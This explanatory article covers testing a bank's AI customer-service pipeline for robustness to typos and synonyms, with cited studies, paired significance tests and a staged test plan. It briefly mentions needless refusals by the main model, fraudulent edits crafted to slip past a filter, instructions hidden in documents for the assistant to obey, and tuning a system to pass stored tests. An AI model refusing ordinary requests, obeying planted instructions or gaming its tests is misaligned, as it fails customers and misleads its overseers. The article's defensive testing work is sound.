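Suppose a customer types "My card was stoeln, please freze it" to the customer-service assistant on a bank's website. The message first reaches a filter, a small encoder classifier that identifies the type of request and blocks abuse. A retriever then searches the bank's help pages. The main model, a large generative model, reads the message and the retrieved pages, writes a reply, and can use a tool to freeze the card. Later, an automatic grader, usually another generative model, scores a sample of the replies.

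| Component | What it reads | What a typo or synonym can cause |
|---|---|---|
| Filter | The message | A blocked request, or abuse that gets through |
| Personal-data detector | The message, before storage | A misspelled name that stays in the records |
| Retriever | The message, or a search query based on it | The wrong help page |
| Main model | Instructions, message and help pages | A misunderstanding or a needless refusal |
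| Tools | Details that the main model passes on | Action on the wrong card |
| Automatic grader | Message, reply and marking rules | A wrong score for the assistant |

A main model that handles typos well can't make up for errors in the filter or retriever. Suppose the filter handles 95% of misspelled messages correctly, the retriever finds the right page for 90% of those, and the main model answers 98% of the remaining messages correctly. The system then succeeds on about 84% of misspelled messages (0.95 × 0.90 × 0.98). A perfect main model would raise this only to 85.5%.

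*vLLM Semantic Router* (2026) describes software in which small classifiers check messages for personal data and for attempts to get round a model's restrictions. If a classifier finds either, the software can return a ready-made reply without contacting the main model. *98× Faster LLM Routing Without a Dedicated GPU* (2026) reports that the same software runs three copies of ModernBERT, a newer encoder, on each request, including one that identifies the topic.

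The filter's confidence threshold also matters. In the design described in *Spyre-Accelerated Retrieval-Augmented Generation on IBM LinuxONE* (2026), a classifier with about 60 million weights passes a message on if it is more than 0.85 confident of the request type. Otherwise, the system asks the user to rephrase, or rewrites the message and tries again. A typo that lowers the confidence from 0.95 to 0.80 might mean one extra question for the customer. But if the typo produces a confident wrong label, the error goes unnoticed, so the tester should count the two outcomes separately.

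### Typos in the retriever and the grader

Perçin, Su and colleagues (2025) tested retrievers and generative models separately and together in *Investigating the Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Generation at the Query Level*. They put random neighbouring-key typos in 10% or 25% of the words in questions from three datasets. Their 12 systems combined four retrievers with three open models of 7 to 8 billion weights. Without documents, the generative models did much worse on misspelled questions. When the researchers supplied the right documents, the models mostly recovered, especially at the lower typo rate. When a retriever chose the documents, the whole system's scores mostly rose and fell with the retriever's.

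The link is weaker for individual questions. In one system, with typos in 25% of the words, the change in the retriever's score had a correlation of 0.40 with the change in the whole system's score, and so explained only about 16% of the variation. For the generative model given the right documents, the correlation was 0.03.

Retrievers that match words handled typos better than retrievers that compare vectors, probably because a typo stops only the misspelled word from matching but can shift the vector for the whole question. The vector-based retrievers did better on long-winded questions, so the bank can't choose a retriever based on typos alone.

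In some assistants, the main model decides whether to search. *How You Ask Matters! Adaptive RAG Robustness to Query Variations* (Jang, Sundriyal and colleagues, 2026) found that people's rewordings of a question changed this decision in up to 55% of cases. Heavy random misspelling, as in "Who is ght childer ar the directer", lowered the accuracy of QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model, from 63.4% to 50.6% on questions that require several facts. It also changed the number of calls to the model by an average of about 105%, so testers should record the number of calls as well as accuracy.

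Jang and colleagues conclude that the larger of their two models was more accurate but not more robust, although their results with a vector-based retriever are more favourable to the larger model. QwQ-32B lost 21% and 23% of its accuracy to misspellings under the two search methods, while Llama 3.1 8B lost 39% and 51%. *QE-RAG* (2025) reports that correcting the query and training the retriever on misspelled queries both reduce the loss.

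The automatic grader can make a stable assistant look unstable. In *Rubric-Conditioned LLM Grading*, Deng, Farber and colleagues (2026) had Qwen 2.5-72B mark students' short science answers, then altered the answers at random. Synonyms reduced the accuracy of the marks most, but some changed the meaning of the answer, so the grader was probably right to change some marks. Typos also reduced accuracy, while paraphrases had little effect.

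Rewording the grader's instructions can also change its verdicts, which *JudgeSense* (2026) sets out to measure. *Judge Reliability Harness* (2026) tests graders with edits that should leave the score unchanged and edits that should reverse it. The bank could check that its grader gives "Your card is frozen" and "We have frozen your card" the same score, and "Your card is not frozen" a different one.

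The bank can also run the grader several times and pass cases where the runs disagree to a person. Deng and colleagues used ten runs per answer. When they required more runs to agree, accuracy on right-or-wrong marking rose from 77.4% to 81.1%, but the share of answers the grader marked without help fell from 98.2% to 85.6%.

### How common are BERT-sized models?

The bank's small filter is a realistic choice in 2026. According to a 2025 community article on Hugging Face, a website where developers share open models, text encoders made up more than 45% of downloads from the 50 most-downloaded publishers, and GPT-type generative models made up 9.5%. *Seq vs Seq* reports that the smaller BERT had 90 million downloads in March 2025.

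Newer figures show the same pattern. According to theCUBE Research's *State of Open Models in 2026*, models with fewer than a billion weights account for 83% of all-time downloads among models that list their size. A small search model called all-MiniLM-L6-v2 had about 1.55 billion downloads in seven months of 2026. No model from 2026 was among the 25 most downloaded, and 13 of the 25 dated from 2022, according to The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026).

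Downloads are a poor measure of use. Automated software may download the same file thousands of times, and the count leaves out commercial models that run on their developers' servers. Many popular encoders are search models rather than classifiers, although search models can misread typos too.

Speed is one reason to keep using small encoders. In *Switchcraft* (2026), encoders choose which large model should handle a request that involves tools. For 200-token requests, DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, took 7.2 milliseconds or less in 95% of cases, compared with 24.2 milliseconds for DeBERTa-v3. The final answers were almost equally accurate, at 78.3% with DistilBERT and 78.6% with DeBERTa-v3.

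*When Do LLMs Replace Fine-Tuned NLU?* (2026) compares a fine-tuned RoBERTa with a prompted generative model on recognising what users want. On one dataset, RoBERTa was 95.9% accurate, 11.8 points ahead of the generative model, and about a thousand times faster. On a broader dataset, the two were level in accuracy. But RoBERTa scored 0% on a set of request types it had not learned, and the generative model did 12.5 points better on very noisy speech transcripts. So a bank could reasonably use a small classifier for clear messages and a generative model for the rest.

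Researchers also still build new classifiers on old encoders. *WADBERT* (Luo, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) combines two BERT-type models to detect attacks on websites, and it scored above 99% on two benchmark datasets. None of these sources reports how many companies run such classifiers, but together they make it likely that BERT-sized models are still used for a good deal of filtering and searching.

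### What to test at each stage

The roles and triggers in this table are suggestions for the bank's assistant.

| Stage | Edits | Random or searched | Who checks validity | What triggers action | Who acts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Design | Typos, synonyms and missing words | Random | Customer-service staff | One component loses far more accuracy than its alternatives | Developers replace it or add spelling correction |
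| Release | The same, plus lookalike and invisible characters | Both | Two staff members who don't see the assistant's answers | One failure on an urgent request, or a significant fall in accuracy | The product manager delays the launch |
| Change | Stored tests and new edits | Both | Staff; native speakers for a new language | A new urgent failure, or a significant loss compared with the old version | Engineers restore the old version |
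| Live use | Errors that customers make | Random sample of messages | Staff with permission to read messages | More failed requests, overall or in one group | The support manager orders an investigation |
| Incident | Variants of the message that failed | Searched | Staff and a fraud specialist | Any valid variant that causes the same failure | The incident manager switches off the faulty part |
| Retirement | Stored tests and new edits on the replacement | Both | Same as at release | An urgent request that only the old system handles | The product manager postpones the switch |

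During design, random edits are enough to compare components, because the bank may drop some of the components. Developers can test each component alone by giving it correct input from the others, as Perçin and colleagues did when they supplied the right documents. They should also list the requests where a single error is serious, such as a report of a stolen card.

Before release, testers also need to search for harmful edits, since fraudsters and abusive users will do so. They should look for edits that make the filter block a genuine request and for edits that get a fraudulent request past it. An edit is valid here if the altered message still makes the same request, which is a looser standard than the one for a claim about synonyms. If the two staff members disagree, a third can decide.

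For urgent requests, such as reports of stolen cards, one valid failure should be enough to delay the launch. These reports make up only a small share of messages, so an average could hide the failure.

### What counts as a change

A new main model is an obvious reason to repeat the tests. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) also lists changes to prompts, retrieval ranking and the document collection as reasons. For example, a new help page can change which page a misspelled question retrieves, even if every model stays the same.

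If the bank rents its main model from another company, the model may change without notice. *AI Assurance* (2026) gives an invented example of a travel assistant that starts ignoring an instruction after an unannounced update, and recommends continuous testing for this reason. A small daily test would catch such a change sooner than a large test at each release.

*Test Before You Deploy* (2026) reports that a database function written by Claude Sonnet 4 passed all its tests one day, but the version it wrote the next day failed one. The paper suggests that the provider had changed something, but a generative model can also write different code on two runs. Repeated runs on each day would have helped to tell these explanations apart. The same small, manual check found that the format of answers changed between Claude versions. For example, some replies included explanations when they should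 have contained only code. A reply in an unexpected format could make the bank's software fail even if the content were correct.

A new tokenizer needs new character-level tests, including tests of invisible characters, because each misspelling now produces different tokens. Compression, which often means storing a model's weights with fewer digits, also requires a new test. Compressed versions may behave differently, so theCUBE Research advises companies to test them separately. The classifier in the LinuxONE design stores its weights as 8-bit whole numbers, so testers would have to use that version rather than the original.

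Tests in a new language need edits designed for that language. Alajmi, Salman and Ahmad (2026), in *Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness in Arabic Language Models*, tested five BERT-type models on positive and negative tweets. Adding diacritics, the marks that show vowels in Arabic, reduced some models' accuracy by 92%, even though the program did not search for the most damaging places to add them. Changing conjunctions in the words that mattered most to the model reduced accuracy by up to 58%.

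The models' training tweets contained no diacritics, so part of the loss may come from unfamiliar characters. Removing the marks before classification might prevent that part. But a different vowel can also change an Arabic word completely, so an Arabic reader has to check whether each altered text is valid. A translated list of English typos would not include changes to diacritics.

### Telling a real fall from chance

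Suppose the bank's testers give the assistant 1,000 messages, then the same messages with one random typo each. The number of correct answers falls from 900 to 870.

| | Correct with typo | Wrong with typo | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct without typo | 850 | 50 | 900 |
| Wrong without typo | 20 | 80 | 100 |
| Total | 870 | 130 | 1,000 |

McNemar's test, which Kostić and colleagues used on reworded questions, here compares the 50 changes in one direction with the 20 in the other. The square root of its statistic is

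z = (50 − 20) ÷ √(50 + 20) ≈ 3.6.

Chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about once in 3,000 tests.

A tester who ignored the pairing would treat the two sets as 2,000 unrelated messages. The average accuracy is 88.5%, which gives

z = (0.90 − 0.87) ÷ √(2 × 0.885 × 0.115 ÷ 1,000) ≈ 2.1.

A gap of that size would occur by chance about once in 28 tests. The paired test is more sensitive here because it compares each message with itself, so differences in difficulty between messages don't add noise. The number of messages still matters, because with 100 messages, of which five are newly wrong and two newly right, the accuracy loss is the same but the paired z is only 1.1.

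Generative models can also answer the same text differently on two runs. McNemar's test allows for this, because random variation should change about as many answers from wrong to right as from right to wrong. But the test doesn't show which of the 70 changes came from typos. If a second run of the original messages changes 40 results, 20 in each direction, typos may have caused only about 30 of the 70.

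Running both versions of every message five times gives a clearer picture.

| Message | Correct without typo | Correct with typo | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeze my card | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 | The typo |
| Why was I charged twice? | 3 of 5 | 3 of 5 | Random variation |
| Close my account | 5 of 5 | 4 of 5 | Unclear |

To estimate the overall effect, let d be the difference in a message's share of correct answers with and without the typo. The testers average d over the n messages and calculate

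z = average of d ÷ (standard deviation of d ÷ √n).

Here n is 1,000, not 5,000, because five answers to one message are not five independent messages.

### Stored tests and fresh attacks

A stored regression set lets testers compare versions of the assistant on the same messages. It should include ordinary requests, urgent ones and every message that has caused a failure. *RADE* (2026) recommends running each update on such a set and on a fresh set of different requests. It also proposes a simple measure of how much the system's behaviour has changed:

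D = share of requests for which the old and new versions choose a different outcome.

The outcomes might be answering, declining, passing the customer to a person or taking an action. If an update changes the outcome for 30 of 1,000 requests, D is 3%. Some of the changes may be improvements, so a person has to review them. D also doesn't count a right answer that becomes wrong, because the outcome is "answer" in both cases, so testers need to score correctness as well.

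Stored adversarial messages favour the new version, just as AdvGLUE's items favoured models that its developers had not used to select them. To compare the old and new versions fairly, testers should run the same search on both, with the same number of tries. Fresh attacks alone wouldn't be enough, because if the attack success rate rose from 20% to 30% after the testers had improved their search, they couldn't tell whether the assistant had become weaker.

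Stored tests also go out of date as the bank introduces products and customers begin to dictate messages instead of typing them. Test messages that the bank publishes or sends to a model's provider may end up in a later model's training data. One sign of this is a growing gap between scores on old messages and scores on new ones of similar difficulty. The bank can keep some messages hidden from its developers, replace part of the set regularly and run the most sensitive tests only on models it hosts itself.

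### Live use, incidents and retirement

Once the assistant is in use, the bank can learn which errors customers make and measure how often they have to rephrase a request, give up or ask for a person. It should break these figures down by language and group where the law allows, because a stable average can hide worse results for a small group.

Sampling messages raises a privacy problem because customers type names, account numbers and sometimes medical details. A detector of personal data that recognises "John Smith" may miss "Jonh Smtih", so the messages with the most useful typos may be the hardest to anonymise automatically.

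The bank can reduce the risk by having a few authorised staff record only the kind of error, such as two swapped letters in "stolen". Testers can then make the same error in invented messages, and the bank can delete the originals on a fixed date. However, invented messages lose some of the context in which people make mistakes.

After an incident, testers should first find out which component failed. If the filter blocked "My card was stoeln", they can search for other misspellings and rewordings that it blocks, because correcting that one spelling would let the original message through without fixing the filter. Engineers should add the failed message and some of its variants to the stored set, and keep other variants hidden to test the repair.

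Before retiring the assistant, the bank should test the replacement on the inputs that made the old system fail, and search it for new failures. The bank should keep testing the old system for as long as that system remains available as a backup. The old filter may still be running in another product, such as the bank's email service, so that product's owners need the list of known failures.

### Assistants that use tools

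A test that compares only written replies can miss what an assistant does. For example, a banking assistant's reply "Your card is frozen" is correct only if the right card is frozen. Testers can run the assistant in a copy of the bank's system with invented accounts and inspect the final state of each account. Comparing the exact steps would be too strict, because the assistant may reach the right result in several ways.

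Some typos change the meaning of a message. If a customer types 4471 instead of 4417, the message identifies a different card, and the assistant should ask for confirmation rather than guess. Luo and colleagues point out that in web requests, changing one character can drastically alter what a computer does. Testers therefore need to treat account numbers, amounts and commands separately from ordinary words.

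Small losses can also add up over many steps. If a typo adds an independent 2% chance of failure at each of ten steps, at least one step fails about 18% of the time. A clear question at the start might prevent many of these failures, so real losses could be smaller.

Testing with synonyms and typos won't reveal whether the assistant obeys an instruction that an attacker has hidden in a document, or whether the bank has given it access to accounts it doesn't need. These dangers need different tests, because an assistant could pass every wording test and still make an unauthorised payment.

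### Precedents, standards and laws

Dynabench, a platform that Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues described in 2021, is an early precedent for repeated testing. People wrote texts to fool a current model, and other people checked the labels. Researchers could then train a new model on the results and start another round with fresh attacks. But the writers could invent whole sentences, so the results don't isolate the effect of a typo or a synonym.

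NIST's 2024 generative AI profile is voluntary. It recommends testing before release, monitoring afterwards and red-teaming against threats such as adversarial prompts, but it does not set a specific test for synonyms or typos.

The European Union's AI Act imposes legal duties, but they depend on the type of system:

- Article 15 requires high-risk systems to be accurate, robust and secure throughout their life. They must be as resilient as possible to errors that arise from interaction with people, which could reasonably include typos. The article also covers inputs that someone has designed to make a model err.
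- Article 72 requires providers of high-risk systems to collect and analyse data on performance after release. It says nothing specific about wording.
- Article 55 requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, meaning the potential for very large-scale harm, to carry out and document adversarial testing. The testing has to address those large risks, not everyday misspellings.

Article 55 has applied since August 2025. It applies to the main model's developer rather than to a bank that merely uses the model. A law that took effect in July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2, 2027, or to August 2, 2028 for AI in products that already fall under EU safety rules, *The National Law Review* reported that month. An assistant that only answers questions and freezes cards would probably not count as high-risk, but one that assessed customers' creditworthiness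 would.

In September 2026, Anthropic committed to embedding outside evaluators, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to do the same, the news agency ANI reported. These evaluators could repeat wording tests on each new model, but they would not test the bank's filter, help pages or prompts, so the bank would still need its own tests.

### The case against constant testing

Cost is the most practical objection. Testing 1,000 messages in their original form and with five kinds of edit, five times each, takes 30,000 calls per update. A small filter running at *Switchcraft*'s 7.2 milliseconds per request would finish in under four minutes. The same test on a large reasoning model could be expensive, so the bank might run it in full only after major changes and use a smaller sample in between.

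Human checks take more time. If three people each spend 20 seconds on every message in a set of 5,000 altered messages, the work takes about 83 hours in total. They need to check the stored set only once, but each new search produces more messages to check. The testers can reduce the work by checking only the messages that caused failures, provided they don't use those results to estimate how many edits of that kind are valid.

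Frequent testing also causes false alarms. A team that makes 40 independent comparisons and acts on every result below the 5% significance level has an 87% chance of at least one false alarm when nothing has changed. Acting only on z-scores above 3 or below −3 lowers this chance to about 10%, but the team will then miss more small losses. It can repeat borderline tests on new messages before restoring an old version. A blocked report of a stolen card needs no significance test, but staff should still confirm that the message is valid and the failure repeatable.

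Developers may also tune the assistant to pass the tests. If they add every failed spelling to a correction list, the score on the stored set will rise while new misspellings still cause errors. Hidden messages and fresh searches make this easier to detect. But developers learn something about the hidden set each time they see the results, so testers have to keep replacing it.

Finally, the effort might do more good elsewhere, because ordinary typos often have only a small effect on large models, and the bank may face greater danger from stolen passwords or an assistant with too much access to accounts. This is a good reason not to test every component equally. It is a weaker reason to test the filter less, because the filter takes little effort to test and can stop an urgent message before the main model receives it.
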